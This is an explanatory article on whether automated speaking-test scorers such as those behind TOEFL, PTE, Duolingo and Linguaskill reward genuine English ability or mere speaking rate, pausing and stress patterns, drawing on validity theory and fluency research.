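# Do automated speaking-test scorers reward language ability or speaking rate, pauses and stress?

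## What is an automated speaking-test scorer meant to measure?

An automated speaking-test scorer is a computer program that grades recorded speech in a language test. The test taker answers questions aloud, often for less than a minute at a time, and the program scores each recording for how well that person speaks the language. Universities use these scores in admissions, employers in hiring and promotion, and some governments in visa decisions.

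The programs give grades close to those of human examiners, but it is less obvious how they do so. A computer can time a pause far more easily than it can judge an argument, and much of what it measures well concerns how an answer is delivered, including its speed, pauses, pronunciation, stress and intonation. People who know a language well tend to speak it quickly and smoothly, so a program could match examiners tolerably well by tracking delivery, with little information about grammar, vocabulary or meaning. Whether that would be a fault depends on what the test's makers set out to measure.

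### Which tests use automated scores

As of late 2026, the best-known English tests split the marking between people and machines in different ways. In the Duolingo English Test, which people take at home, AI scores every answer, according to Duolingo's *Scoring Guide for Teachers* (2026). Human proctors review each test for cheating, and universities can play back one longer speaking sample.

Pearson, the British education company, runs PTE Academic. According to Pearson's *PTE changes 2025*, AI scores every response, and people also mark the content of answers in seven of the 22 question types, four of them speaking tasks. If the two marks differ, a second person decides. Only the AI scores fluency and pronunciation, which Pearson says protects test takers from examiners who might judge their accents. According to Pearson's *Scoring Information for Teachers and Partners*, a test taker who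 disputes the result can have people re-mark every extended answer.

The American organisation ETS launched a new version of its TOEFL iBT test in January 2026. ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* (2026) states that its AI engine scores the speaking answers and that human ratings are used to train and check the engine. It is hard to tell how many answers a person hears. The *TOEFL iBT Technical Manual* (Manna, Li and colleagues, 2025) states that raters step in when the engine's confidence is low and review a random sample, but also that more than one rater scores each test taker's responses. TOEFL ITP Speaking, a separate ETS test, uses automatic scoring.

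IELTS still uses a trained human examiner, who gives four separate marks in a face-to-face interview and averages them (Ren and Blackhurst, 2026, *Comparing New TOEFL 2026 with Former TOEFL 2023 and IELTS*).

### From recording to grade

*Building a validity argument for the Speaking test* (Xu, Brenchley and colleagues, 2020) describes what happens to a recording in Linguaskill, Cambridge's computer-based English test for companies and educational institutions, as it worked in June 2020. Suppose a test taker answers a question about city life with "I like cities because, um, there is always something to do."

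Automatic speech recognition (ASR) first turns the recording into a transcript. Cambridge's partners trained their recogniser on the speech of language learners. Recognisers commonly also supply a start and end time for each word, which a program can use to calculate the length of the silence on either side of "um".

A second module uses the audio and transcript to compute features, which are numbers that describe the answer. Some measure fluency, and others measure pronunciation accuracy or vocabulary variety. The last component, the grader, is a statistical model that converts the features into a probability for each possible score.

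Linguaskill's grader also produces an uncertainty figure, which rises when an answer is unlike those in its training data. A human examiner marks the answer when that figure is too high, when the recording is poor, or when the speech recogniser has low confidence in its transcript, which can mean the person is not speaking English. Examiners also mark answers with very low or very high machine scores, because Cambridge found the program less reliable at both ends of the scale.

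An automated scorer is built to reproduce human raters' scores, so it measures speaking ability only indirectly, through those scores. ETS's *Using AI for faster and better scoring* (2024) describes the process: human raters score a set of answers, and developers then build a model that replicates those scores. On a sample of 1,521 TOEFL speaking responses, Manna and colleagues report a correlation of 0.89 between the engine's scores and the average human rating, where 1 would mean that the two rise and fall exactly together. The correlation between two human raters was 0.96. Duolingo reports that its AI agrees with human scores about 85% of the time, roughly as often as two humans agree with each other. Neither figure shows which properties of the answers produced the agreement.

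### Four designs

Xu and colleagues describe Linguaskill's program as a feature-based scorer, meaning that its designers chose the measurements and the grader combines them. The TOEFL engine appears to work the same way. For its interview task, Manna and colleagues' examples of measurements include speaking rate, number of pauses, correctness of pronunciation, naturalness of syllable stress, vocabulary diversity and grammatical accuracy. An outsider with such a list and the weight given to each measurement could tell what the score rewards, but providers rarely publish the weights.

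Developers build a transcript-based neural scorer without the list. They take a neural network that has already learned patterns of language from a large body of text and train it on transcripts to predict examiners' scores. The network receives no sound, but delivery can still affect the transcript, since a fast talker fits more words into a 45-second limit and unclear pronunciation causes recognition errors.

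An audio-based neural scorer processes the recording itself, using a network trained on many hours of speech. Training produces internal measurements that the developers did not choose and cannot easily read afterwards. Transcript-based and audio-based networks both count as end-to-end scorers because they go from input to score without hand-picked features.

Developers can also use a large language model, the kind of system behind general chatbots. They give it the scoring instructions and a transcript, or the recording if the model accepts sound, and ask for a grade. Some also train it further on examiners' scores. The model can write out reasons for its grade, but even plausible reasons may not be what produced the grade.

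Duolingo does not tell teachers which kind of network it uses, but it does explain that its AI "does not judge speaking and writing in the same way a human rater does", and that the features it measures serve as clues to ability. Such a clue is a proxy, meaning a measurable feature that correlates with the ability in some population but is not the ability itself. A proxy becomes a shortcut when a trained model gives it more weight than the test's definition of speaking ability justifies.

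### The vocabulary of validity

The construct is the ability that a test is meant to measure. It needs a definition in words because nobody can observe it directly. As de Jong (2023) writes in *Assessing Second Language Speaking Proficiency*, "No tape measure or stopwatch can gauge someone's speaking abilities." De Jong's definition has two main parts. Linguistic competence ranges from sounds and words to whole conversations, and strategic competence includes skills such as finding a way around a missing word. De Jong chose "competence" over "knowledge" to include how quickly a person uses what they know. ETS defines the TOEFL construct as a mixture of basic skills that predict general proficiency and the ability to communicate in academic and daily life.

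Validity is how far the evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the construct. The psychologist Samuel Messick set out the standard version of this idea in 1989. He treated validity as a property of how scores are interpreted, so the same test can have high validity for one purpose and low validity for another. For example, a score for repeating sentences might be a good measure of pronunciation but a poor guide to how someone would cope in a seminar.

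Messick also named two ways scores can go wrong. One is construct-irrelevant variance, which means differences in scores that come from something other than the construct. For example, Xu and colleagues warn that poor audio is likely to reduce speech recognition accuracy significantly, so two people with the same command of English could get different marks because one has a bad microphone or lives on a noisy road.

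Construct underrepresentation occurs when a score fails to reflect important parts of the construct. The test's tasks can cause it. De Jong counts conversation as part of speaking, including predicting how the other person's sentence will continue, but test takers have little chance to show this when the interviewer is recorded and cannot react to their answers. The scorer can also cause it. Ren and Blackhurst compared TOEFL's published rubric, the written criteria for each score, with the features ETS has published for its scoring engine. The rubric's criteria include whether an interview answer stays on topic and develops its point, but Ren and Blackhurst found no published feature that measures this. Their report comes from IELTS, a direct competitor of TOEFL, and ETS presents its list only as examples, so the engine may have a relevance feature that ETS has not named. However, ETS does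 list similarity to the question as a feature for one of the TOEFL writing tasks but not for the interview.

A scorer that gave too much weight to speed would have both faults. Some people would gain marks just for talking fast, and grammar and vocabulary would count for less than the test's makers intended.

Michael Kane, another testing theorist, turned Messick's broad notion into a working method, the validity argument. The test's makers write down every inference that leads from a performance to a decision, then look for evidence for and against each. Manna and colleagues set out five such claims for TOEFL: the scoring is accurate; the score would be much the same with other questions and other raters; it reflects language proficiency in academic and daily life; that proficiency explains how well people use English at university; and admissions officers can base sound decisions on it.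 If one claim fails, those after it are undermined. Agreement with examiners supports the first claim, that the scoring is accurate. The concern about delivery bears on the third, that the score reflects proficiency. For that claim, Manna and colleagues list "potential" evidence, such as showing that high-scoring and low-scoring answers differ in the ways theory predicts.

### What the rubrics say about delivery

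Published criteria leave little doubt that delivery is part of what speaking tests are meant to measure. IELTS gives four marks for speaking, including one for pronunciation and one for fluency and coherence together. Duolingo's six speaking criteria include fluency and pronunciation. Duolingo explains on its blog that fluency covers speed and chunking (grouping words into phrases), and that pronunciation covers intelligibility, intonation, rhythm and lexical stress (the extra prominence of one syllable in a word, as in REcord and reCORD). Cambridge examiners mark pronunciation and fluency in four of the five parts of Linguaskill. In the remaining part, reading aloud, they mark only how the speech sounds.

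A scorer can therefore count pauses and still measure the right thing. How much such cues should contribute, and in what form, remains open. In the manual's rubric, a top mark in the TOEFL interview calls for a "good conversational speaking pace" with "appropriate and natural use of pauses", which describes a suitable middle range. The examples of the engine's features, however, include speaking rate and number of pauses, which are plain quantities. If the engine adds credit for each extra word per minute, it will reward people for speaking faster than a conversational pace. ETS may well guard against this, but the manual does not give the formula.

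The rubric also mentions pace only in its descriptions of scores 3, 4 and 5. At 3, frequent or lengthy pauses make the answer choppy. The descriptions of scores 1 and 2 are based on relevance, intelligibility and range of language. Examiners are not instructed to separate a 1 from a 2 by speed, but the program has a speaking rate for every answer.

The gap is wider in TOEFL's other speaking task, Listen and Repeat, in which test takers hear seven sentences and repeat each one. The human rubric covers how exactly the person repeats the sentence and how intelligible the repetition is. It sets no standard for speed or pausing, and its closest reference to either is a remark that a speaker may struggle over a word and become harder to understand. Yet Manna and colleagues list fluency as one of the engine's three scoring dimensions for this task, with speaking rate, run length, pauses and hesitations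 as example features. ETS can defend the choice because its general description of the task mentions fluent speech. But the engine still measures features that the raters' instructions barely cover, and any use it makes of them must come from patterns in the raters' scores.

### Measuring time in speech

Research on fluency often uses four timing measures that are easy to confuse. For example, suppose speaker A gives a 20-second answer containing 45 syllables, with 5 pauses inside it that total 5 seconds. The pauses divide the answer into 6 runs, or stretches of unbroken speech. Speaker B also produces 45 syllables in 20 seconds but pauses only twice, for a total of 2 seconds, which makes 3 runs.

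| Measure | Calculation | Speaker A | Speaker B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech rate | syllables ÷ total time | 45 ÷ 20 = 2.25 per second | 45 ÷ 20 = 2.25 per second |
| Articulation rate | syllables ÷ time spent speaking | 45 ÷ 15 = 3.0 per second | 45 ÷ 18 = 2.5 per second |
| Pause ratio | silent time ÷ total time | 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25 | 2 ÷ 20 = 0.10 |
| Mean length of run | syllables ÷ number of runs | 45 ÷ 6 = 7.5 syllables | 45 ÷ 3 = 15 syllables |

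Speech rate is the articulation rate multiplied by the share of time that is not silent. For A, this is 3.0 × 0.75 = 2.25. B has the same speech rate but talks more slowly and hardly pauses, while A talks quickly between long pauses. A scorer that used only speech rate would give them the same score, while one that used mean length of run would score B much higher.

The results also depend on the minimum length of a pause and the unit used to measure speaking rate. A common minimum for a pause is a quarter of a second. With a lower one, the program starts to count the brief closures in consonants such as p and t as pauses. ETS gives words per minute as its example of a fluency feature. Because long words take longer to say, counting words puts a person who says "metropolitan" at a slight disadvantage to one who says "city".

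## Are speaking rate and pauses part of speaking ability?

Speech rate and pause ratio are measurements of a recording. They are evidence of how well the speaker knows English only if knowing the language better makes people talk faster or pause less, and other causes, such as habit or temperament, do not outweigh that effect.

### Three kinds of fluency

In everyday use, someone who is "fluent" in French simply speaks French well. Language testers usually mean something narrower, the speed and smoothness of speech, which they treat as one part of speaking ability alongside the accuracy and complexity of the language. De Jong (2018), in *Fluency in Second Language Testing*, explains how Norman Segalowitz, a psychologist, divided this narrower sense into three in 2010:

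- Cognitive fluency is how efficiently the mental processes behind speech work.
- Utterance fluency is the measurable smoothness of the speech itself, including its speed and pauses.
- Perceived fluency is what listeners infer about the speaker's cognitive fluency from what they hear.

A computer can measure only utterance fluency, and an examiner's fluency mark records perceived fluency. Testers care about an ability closer to cognitive fluency, and only the part specific to the language of the test, since some people are also slow and hesitant in their first language (L1). The three kinds of fluency are usually correlated, but someone reciting a memorised answer can have excellent utterance fluency and still struggle to build a new sentence.

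### How language knowledge could affect timing

Psycholinguists broadly agree that a speaker decides what to say, finds the words, grammar and sounds to express it, and then moves the mouth. People plan the next phrase while they are still saying the current one. If the next phrase is not ready in time, they have to stop, say "um" or repeat something.

People find words and build sentences mostly automatically in their first language. In a second language (L2), they rely more on slow, deliberate recall, so they run out of planned speech more often. L2 speakers who find words and build sentences faster should therefore speak faster and pause less.

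But deciding what to say also takes time. In "I like cities because, um, there is always something to do", the speaker may have said "um" while thinking of a reason to like cities rather than searching for the English words, in which case the "um" has nothing to do with their English.

There is a good argument for counting processing speed as part of speaking ability. In her 2023 review, de Jong notes that the gap between turns in a conversation is about 200 milliseconds, but producing a single word from scratch takes about a second and a short clause takes 1.5 seconds. People must therefore plan their replies while the other person is still talking. A learner who knew thousands of words but needed several seconds to find each one could hardly take part. The linguist Jan Hulstijn puts both knowledge and processing speed at the core of second-language proficiency. On this view, quick processing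 is part of the ability being tested and speaking rate is a proxy for it, though how good a proxy is an empirical question.

### Measuring knowledge separately from speech

The easiest way to study the question is to have raters score recordings and check whether the scores rise with speaking rate. This can be circular, because raters who are told to listen for pauses will give scores that reflect pauses. De Jong gives the example of PTE Academic. Pearson checked the test's automatic fluency scores against scores from human raters, whose rubric specified numbers of hesitations and lengths of smooth runs. The program measured similar things, so its agreement with the raters is unsurprising.

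In *Facets of speaking proficiency* (2012), de Jong and colleagues avoided much of this problem by testing language skills separately. They gave eight speaking tasks to 181 learners and 54 native speakers of Dutch, and judges rated the answers for functional adequacy, meaning how well a speaker gets the message across. The participants also completed six other tasks that measured nine skills, including vocabulary, grammar, pronunciation and how quickly they named pictures and built sentences.

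Together, the skills explained 76% of the variance in ratings of functional adequacy. Two measures, both from a delayed picture-naming task, had no significant relationship with the ratings. This task measures how quickly people can say a word they have already had time to find. Finding words and building sentences quickly seemed to help people communicate, but moving the mouth quickly did not.

The same group then tested how well such skills predict the timing of speech in 179 learners. *Linguistic skills and speaking fluency in a second language* (2013) reports that the skills explained 50% of the variance in average syllable duration. This is the inverse of articulation rate, so 4 syllables per second of speaking time gives an average duration of 0.25 seconds. The skills explained 22% of the variance in the number of silent pauses and only 5% in their average length. How fast learners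 spoke between pauses was therefore a much better indicator of their Dutch than how long they paused.

The 50% figure may overstate the role of language ability, because the predictors included how quickly people articulated words in a naming task. Someone who says single words quickly will probably say sentences quickly too, however good their Dutch is.

Handley and Wang (2023), in *What Do the Measures of Utterance Fluency Employed in Automatic Speech Evaluation*, used a similar design without a separate measure of articulation speed. The participants were 60 Chinese master's students with intermediate English. Each spoke for two minutes about a holiday or a journey, as in part of the IELTS test, and the researchers measured the first minute. Eight university students who were native English speakers rated functional adequacy, and four of them heard each recording. The raters had no training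 beyond the task instructions and some practice recordings. The learners also took tests of vocabulary, grammar and processing speed.

These tests explained 32% of the variance in articulation rate, which is less than in the Dutch study but still substantial. Vocabulary size was the only measure that clearly predicted articulation rate when the researchers took the others into account. Because the vocabulary test was on paper, a listener's impression could not have produced this link.

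Handley and Wang also used six measures of utterance fluency to predict ratings of functional adequacy. Five measured timing (articulation rate, and the number and length of pauses within and at the ends of clauses), and the sixth counted repetitions. Together they explained 60% of the variance. Speakers who articulated faster, paused less often within clauses and repeated themselves less often tended to get higher ratings.

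The tests of knowledge and processing explained only 37% of the variance in the same ratings, so the way people spoke for one minute predicted the listeners' judgements better than six language tests did. Perhaps smooth speech reflects an ability to use English in real time that the tests missed. The grammar test, for example, had low reliability. Or smooth delivery may have made a message seem clearer or more informative than it was. The raters could hear how fluent the speakers were, even though they had no instructions to listen for fluency.

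### What listeners respond to

Studies based on ordinary test scores find strong links between scores and timing. Ginther and colleagues (2010) analysed 150 people who took Purdue University's Oral English Proficiency Test. *Assessment of fluency in the Test of English for Educational Purposes* (Tavakoli, Kendon and colleagues, 2023) reports that these people's scores correlated at 0.72 with both speech rate and mean length of run, and at 0.61 with articulation rate. The scores had practically no correlation with filled pauses such as "um" (0.04).

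The test's scoring criteria included fluency, so the link between fluency and scores is probably partly circular. Ginther and colleagues also warned that people who spoke for longer between pauses often used more complex language, so raters may have been rewarding the language rather than the lack of pauses.

Bernstein, Cheng and Suzuki (2010), in *Fluency and structural complexity as predictors of L2 oral proficiency*, compared these two explanations more directly, using spontaneous speech from learners of English and Spanish. They found that timing measures gave at least as much information about proficiency as measures of language complexity. However, their standard for proficiency was also human ratings based on rubrics.

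The largest meta-analyses of this research measure different outcomes. *The relationship between utterance and perceived fluency* (Suzuki, Kormos and Uchihara, 2021) combined 263 results from 22 studies on perceived fluency, which is how fluent listeners thought the speakers were. Speech rate alone explained about 58% of the variance in perceived fluency. This is good evidence that people hear fast speech with few pauses as fluent, but it does not show that fast speakers have better grammar or a larger vocabulary. A newer meta-analysis of 71 studies from 1959 to 2023, *Diving Deep Into the Relationship Between Speech Fluency and Second Language Proficiency*, found strong positive correlations between speed and proficiency.

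Correlations cannot show that timing itself changes a listener's judgement, because fast speakers may also make fewer mistakes or have more pleasant voices. Bosker and colleagues (2014) therefore altered the speed of recordings and the number and length of their pauses, then asked people to rate how fluent the speech sounded. According to de Jong, all three changes affected the ratings. The speaker and the words stayed the same, so the differences must have come from timing.

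This result confirms that a program that measures timing is measuring something listeners use. But the listeners reacted to the length of pauses, which had almost no relationship with language skills in the 2013 Dutch study. If raters lower their scores for long pauses, a program trained on those scores will do so too, whether or not the pauses reflect poor language ability. *The multidimensionality of second language oral fluency* (Suzuki, 2021) similarly found that the relative importance of speed, pauses and repairs depends on whether they are used to predict perceived or cognitive fluency.

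### Where a pause falls

Consider two ways of saying the same thing, with a one-second pause in each:

- "I like cities because there is always something to do. [pause] My brother prefers the country."
- "I like cities because there is always [pause] something to do. My brother prefers the country."

A program that measures only the number and length of pauses would treat these answers as identical. But in the first, the speaker pauses after finishing a thought and may be deciding what to say next, while in the second, the speaker pauses partway through a clause and is more likely to be searching for a word or working out the grammar.

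A fair amount of evidence supports this distinction. Several studies have found that second-language speakers pause within clauses more often than native speakers do. Kahng (2014) collected overall proficiency ratings using criteria that did not mention fluency. De Jong reports that these ratings were related to pauses within sentence-like units, but not to pauses between them or to pause length. Kahng also asked speakers why they had hesitated. Less proficient speakers more often described trouble putting their ideas into English, while more proficient speakers talked more about what to say.

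Handley and Wang found the same pattern in ratings of functional adequacy. People who paused more often within clauses tended to get lower ratings (a correlation of −0.49), but the number of pauses at clause ends had almost no correlation with ratings (0.05). However, Handley and Wang's tests of knowledge and processing explained only 10% of the variance in pauses within clauses. Such pauses clearly matter to listeners, but it is less certain that they reveal gaps in a speaker's English.

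They also found, more surprisingly, that learners with better vocabulary and grammar tended to pause for longer at the ends of clauses, as did those who were quicker to name pictures. The study had only 60 participants, so this may not hold elsewhere. But it is a reason not to simply deduct marks for long pauses, since that would penalize some of the learners who know more English.

Pauses can even help listeners, who pay closer attention after a hesitation and expect something difficult or unfamiliar. Native speakers hesitate often, especially before rare words. De Jong therefore argues that scoring criteria should allow for natural pauses even at the highest levels, as the 2026 TOEFL rubric does, and that where a pause falls should matter more than how long it lasts.

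The distinction is harder to build into a program. Handley and Wang list the fluency measures that developers had considered for three scoring systems, from Pearson, ETS and Cambridge, in papers published between 2009 and 2015. Many measure the number or length of pauses, but none depends on where in a clause the pauses fall. Graham and Nolan, in *Articulation rate as a metric in spoken language assessment*, point out that automated systems have difficulty telling a sentence break from a hesitation. They recommend articulation rate partly because it leaves out pauses and so avoids this problem.

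### Speaking style in the first language

De Jong, Groenhout and colleagues (2015), in *Second language fluency*, imagine two immigrants, Oscar and Mark, who speak Dutch equally well. Mark says "uhm" all the time in his first language. He also says it far more often than Oscar when speaking Dutch, which might make his Dutch seem worse.

To see how common this is, the researchers recorded 27 native English speakers and 24 native Turkish speakers. Each completed up to eight tasks in Dutch and eight similar ones in their first language. Every measure of fluency in Dutch correlated with the same measure in the first language, but to very different degrees. The correlation was 0.37 for syllable duration, 0.62 for the number of silent pauses, 0.73 for filled pauses and 0.76 for the length of pauses between sentence-like units.

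Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance that two measures have in common, which is about 14% for syllable duration and 58% for pauses between units. People who take long breaks between sentences in Dutch also tend to take them when speaking another language.

The researchers then compared these measures with scores on a written test of Dutch vocabulary, which they used as an estimate of proficiency. Syllable duration explained 30% of the variance in vocabulary scores, the number of silent pauses 17% and the number of filled pauses 9%. Pause length explained 1% or 2%, which was not statistically significant.

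They also tried to remove personal style from the measures. They used each person's speech in their first language to predict their speech in Dutch, and kept only the difference between the prediction and the actual result. For example, if the prediction from someone's English was an average of 280 milliseconds per Dutch syllable but the person took 310, the corrected value would be 30 milliseconds. With this correction, syllable duration explained 41% of the variance in vocabulary scores instead of 30%. The correction made no significant difference for any other measure.

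So even the best timing measure includes some personal style unrelated to the second language. A large test cannot easily remove it. De Jong argues that recording everyone in their first language poses practical problems, and that giving each person a different baseline could make a high-stakes test less fair. Two people who sounded exactly alike in English might get different scores.

### Is faster always better?

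Most of these studies report correlations, which describe how well a straight line fits the data. But speaking faster helps only up to a point, and Graham and Nolan note that research suggests a curved relationship between speech rate and proficiency.

Studies of individual tests found similar results. Tavakoli and colleagues describe an earlier study of the British Council's Aptis test, with 32 test takers at four levels of the Common European Framework of Reference, which runs from A1 (beginner) to C2 (most proficient). Speaking speed increased from A2 to B2 (upper intermediate) but not from B2 to C1. With only eight people at each level, the study could easily have missed a small increase. In their own study of 56 people taking the University of Reading's Test of English for Educational Purposes, speed distinguished the two lower score levels from the two higher ones.

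If the relationship does flatten out, speaking rate is most useful for separating weaker speakers from good ones. Giving equal credit for every extra syllable per second would then make sense at lower levels but not among advanced speakers.

This may also help explain why articulation rate predicts scores so much better in some studies than in others. Graham and Nolan found that it explained 30% of the variance in proficiency scores among 69 speakers of Polish, Arabic and Dutch, whose English ranged from A1 to C2. The correlations reported by Ginther and colleagues and by Handley and Wang correspond to about 37% and 24% of the variance, respectively. In Uehara's 2026 dataset, however, articulation rate did not predict scores.

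A group of mostly advanced speakers could produce a result like that, since they may all be on the flat part of the curve. But the range of ability isn't the only factor. Handley and Wang's learners were all at neighbouring levels, B1 and B2, and articulation rate still predicted their ratings fairly well.

Measurement is another possible reason. Graham and Nolan counted individual speech sounds, while the other studies counted syllables. A program that detects syllables without a transcript will also count "um" and repeated words as speech. Handley and Wang left out 11 of their 76 original volunteers because their recordings were noisy or because background noise had produced extreme fluency measurements. A dataset that kept such recordings would probably show a weaker relationship.

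The speakers' first languages could also matter, since some languages are typically spoken faster than others, but these differences do not always carry over to a second language. In the 2015 study, Turkish speakers had shorter syllables in Turkish than English speakers had in English, yet the two groups spoke Dutch at about the same speed. Speaking rate also becomes less informative if test takers know that it affects their automated score and rush to raise it.

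### Which measures have the best support?

The table combines results from Handley and Wang with the first-language correlations from de Jong and colleagues. An ideal measure would be strongly related to functional adequacy, depend heavily on language knowledge and processing, and depend little on how someone speaks their first language.

| Measure | Correlation with functional adequacy | Variance explained by knowledge and processing | Correlation with first-language speech |
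|---|---|---|---|
| Articulation rate | 0.49 | 32% | 0.37 |
| Number of pauses within clauses | −0.49 | 10% | 0.62 (all silent pauses) |
| Length of pauses within clauses | −0.20 | 21% | 0.65 (within sentence-like units) |
| Number of pauses at clause ends | 0.05 | 6% | 0.62 (all silent pauses) |
| Length of pauses at clause ends | 0.08 | 22% | 0.76 (between sentence-like units) |

Articulation rate has the best support, at least up to an upper-intermediate level. It is the only measure here that does well in all three columns, and it predicts vocabulary scores that were produced without listeners. But it is far from a complete measure of ability, and Handley and Wang conclude that scorers need to combine fluency with measures of pronunciation, vocabulary and grammar.

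The number of pauses within clauses comes second. There is a convincing explanation for why such pauses should reflect trouble with the language, and listeners give lower ratings to people who make more of them, even when not told to. But the number of these pauses has no strong link with scores on separate tests of language skill.

Speech rate and mean length of run are harder to classify as part of speaking ability or not. They had the highest correlations with scores in the study by Ginther and colleagues, and they tend to improve as people learn. In a three-year study of 12 learners of French, for example, speaking rate and mean length of run increased, but average pause length did not change. However, both measures depend on articulation rate and on pauses of every kind, including those between sentences.

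The evidence on filled pauses is inconsistent. They were unrelated to scores on the Purdue test, but Révész and colleagues (2016) found them the best predictor of communicative success among the measures they studied. Filled pauses also depend heavily on personal habit.

Pause length has the least support as a part of speaking ability, especially at the ends of clauses. Handley and Wang found that learners who built sentences faster made shorter pauses within clauses, so the length of those pauses may partly reflect language ability. But average pause length, regardless of location, barely reflected language skills in the 2013 Dutch study and did not improve among the learners of French. Pause length still affects how fluent a person sounds, so a scorer trained to match human ratings could easily learn to rely on it.

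## Are stress and rhythm part of speaking ability?

Speakers of English make some syllables longer, louder, higher in pitch or clearer than others. Listeners use this pattern to recognise words and work out which part of a sentence matters most, so there is a good case for testing it. But a program can measure how regular the pattern is without checking whether the speaker stressed the right syllables.

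### How a program finds stress

Lexical stress is the emphasis on a particular syllable within a word. English speakers say PHOtograph but phoTOGraphy, and the spelling does not mark the difference. Polish speakers nearly always stress the second-to-last syllable, and Korean does not use stress to distinguish words, so many learners of English have to get used to a new system.

Sentence stress is emphasis on a word in a sentence. "I like *cities*" could answer a question about where someone wants to live, while "*I* like cities" suggests that someone else doesn't. Rhythm is the pattern of strong and weak syllables over a longer stretch of speech. In "there is always something to do", most British and American speakers shorten "to" and hold "do" longer.

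To find the stressed syllables, a program typically lines up the transcript with the recording, measures the length, loudness and pitch of each vowel, and compares them with those of neighbouring vowels. If the first vowel in "record" lasts 140 milliseconds and the second 70, and the first is also louder and higher, the program will probably label it REcord.

Native English listeners rely most on vowel quality to tell whether a syllable is stressed. They hear it as stressed if its vowel is full, and as unstressed if its vowel is reduced to a weak "uh", like the first sound in "about". A program that uses only length, loudness and pitch therefore misses the cue those listeners rely on most.

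### Does misplaced stress make speech harder to understand?

*Intelligibility and the Listener* (Field, 2005) tested how stress affects the recognition of two-syllable words. Field recorded each word with normal stress and again with the stress on the other syllable, then asked teenagers to write down what they heard. Misplaced stress made words harder to recognise for both native and non-native listeners. Moving the stress from the first syllable to the second did more harm than moving it the other way.

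Sentence stress also affects understanding. In a 2004 experiment, Laura Hahn played American undergraduates a short lecture by a non-native speaker, with the main stresses in the right places, in the wrong places or missing. Students who heard the version with correct stress remembered more of the lecture.

But some stress errors interfere with understanding more than others. *Vowel Quality and Direction of Stress Shift in a Predictive Model* (2021) describes an experiment at Iowa State University with 38 native and 31 non-native English speakers. They heard words of two to five syllables, judged whether each was pronounced correctly, and typed the word they thought the speaker meant. The researchers varied how many vowels changed along with the stress. "ALternative" keeps the usual vowels, "PROgressive" changes one and "eCONomics" changes two.

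Stress errors did the most harm to understanding when they also changed the vowels. When the stress moved to an earlier syllable and the vowels stayed the same, native listeners usually did not notice, and seven of them accepted every such word as correct. They noticed nearly all the errors that changed two vowels. Field's results qualify this slightly. Native listeners coped better with misplaced stress when a normally weak vowel became full, so a full vowel in an unexpected place may harm understanding less than a weak one.

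A scorer that counted misplaced stresses would penalize "ALternative" and "eCONomics" equally. If the aim is to measure how well people can be understood, "ALternative" should lower the score little or not at all.

Studies of listeners' ratings provide less evidence about stress in particular. *Suprasegmental Measures of Accentedness and Judgments of Language Learner Proficiency* (Kang, Rubin and Pickering, 2010) calculated 29 measures of speed, pausing, stress and pitch from 26 one-minute TOEFL answers. Together, these explained 50% of the variance in 188 American undergraduates' ratings of proficiency and ease of understanding. But that figure includes the contribution of speed and pauses, and the proficiency form asked about accent and rate of speech. Because there were more measures than speakers, some of the fit could also be due to chance.

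### Being understood and sounding native

Researchers distinguish three qualities of second-language speech. Intelligibility is how much listeners actually understand, comprehensibility is how easy they find the speech to understand, and accentedness is how different it sounds from a native variety. In 2005, the linguist John Levis argued that teachers should aim for intelligibility instead of a native accent, and *Teaching for Intelligibility* (2026) reviews how far research and teaching have followed that advice.

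The choice of target matters for stress because some stress measures may mainly reflect accent. In *Relative salience of suprasegmental features on judgments* (2010), 58 American undergraduates rated international teaching assistants. Word stress and pitch range best predicted how accented the assistants sounded, but ease of understanding was mostly associated with speaking rate. A scorer that rewarded native-like stress and pitch could therefore penalise a foreign accent that causes listeners little trouble.

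Linguists often describe established varieties of English, such as Singapore, Indian and Nigerian English, as having more even syllables and fewer weak vowels than British English. Someone who grew up speaking English in Singapore may have this rhythm and complete command of the language. If a scorer took points off for this rhythm, it would add construct-irrelevant variance to the scores.

Such differences can still cause misunderstandings. In a 1997 study by Mohamed Benrabah, British listeners transcribed the speech of people from India, Nigeria and Algeria. They heard "UPset" as "absent" and "seCONdary" as "country". But listeners used to those stress patterns might have had no difficulty, so the errors may be partly due to the British listeners' unfamiliarity with them.

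Many English conversations involve no native speakers. The linguist Jennifer Jenkins argued in 2000 that word stress matters little in them. McCrocklin, in *The Role Of Word Stress In English As A Lingua Franca*, objects that Jenkins's evidence may amount to only a couple of hours of recorded speech. Field's results also count against her claim, since misplaced stress made words harder to understand for non-native listeners as well as native ones.

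There is good evidence for penalising stress errors that make words hard to recognise, but the case for rewarding a particular rhythm is much weaker.

### What SpeechRater's stress features reward

ETS first used its SpeechRater scoring engine for TOEFL practice tests in 2006 and later for TOEFL itself. *Developing an Automatic Pronunciation Scorer* (Cai, Naismith and colleagues, 2025, *Language Learning*) summarises SpeechRater's published pronunciation features. Five concern individual sounds, five stress, two tone (the movement of pitch) and 12 rhythm. The authors work for Duolingo, an ETS competitor, but their summary draws on ETS's own publications.

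According to Cai and colleagues, the stress features give higher scores for shorter and more uniform distances between stressed syllables. Bamdev, Grover and colleagues (2021) used these features in their scorer, described in *Automated Speech Scoring System Under The Lens*. One is the percentage of syllables that are stressed. The other four are the average distance between stressed syllables and the variation in that distance, each measured in both syllables and seconds.

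None of these depends on whether the speaker stressed the right syllable. Suppose two people say "City traffic bothers people" at the same steady speed, one as "CIty TRAffic BOthers PEOple" and the other as "ciTY trafFIC boTHERS peoPLE". The table compares them with a third person, who says "I like CIties because there is ALways SOMEthing to DO" with correct stress.

| Measure | City traffic, correct stress | City traffic, wrong stress | I like cities, correct stress |
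|---|---|---|---|
| Share of syllables stressed | 4 of 8 (50%) | 4 of 8 (50%) | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Distances between stresses, in syllables | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 6, 2, 3 |
| Average distance | 2 | 2 | 3.7 |
| Average deviation from that distance | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Stresses on the right syllable | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The first two speakers differ only on the last measure, which is not one of the five features. The third speaker makes no mistakes but does worse than the second on both average distance and regularity, because stresses are not evenly spaced in ordinary English sentences.

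The distances in seconds also depend on speed. A distance of two syllables lasts 0.5 seconds at four syllables per second and 0.4 seconds at five, so a faster speaker gets a better value without changing the stress.

These features can still correlate with examiners' scores. Learners who stop to search for words leave long, irregular gaps between stresses, so evenly spaced stresses may partly reflect fluency. The second speaker would probably lose marks on other features, since "ciTY" might cause speech-recognition errors or produce unusual vowel lengths. ETS may also have changed the features, since its 2026 manual lists "naturalness of syllable stress" as an example.

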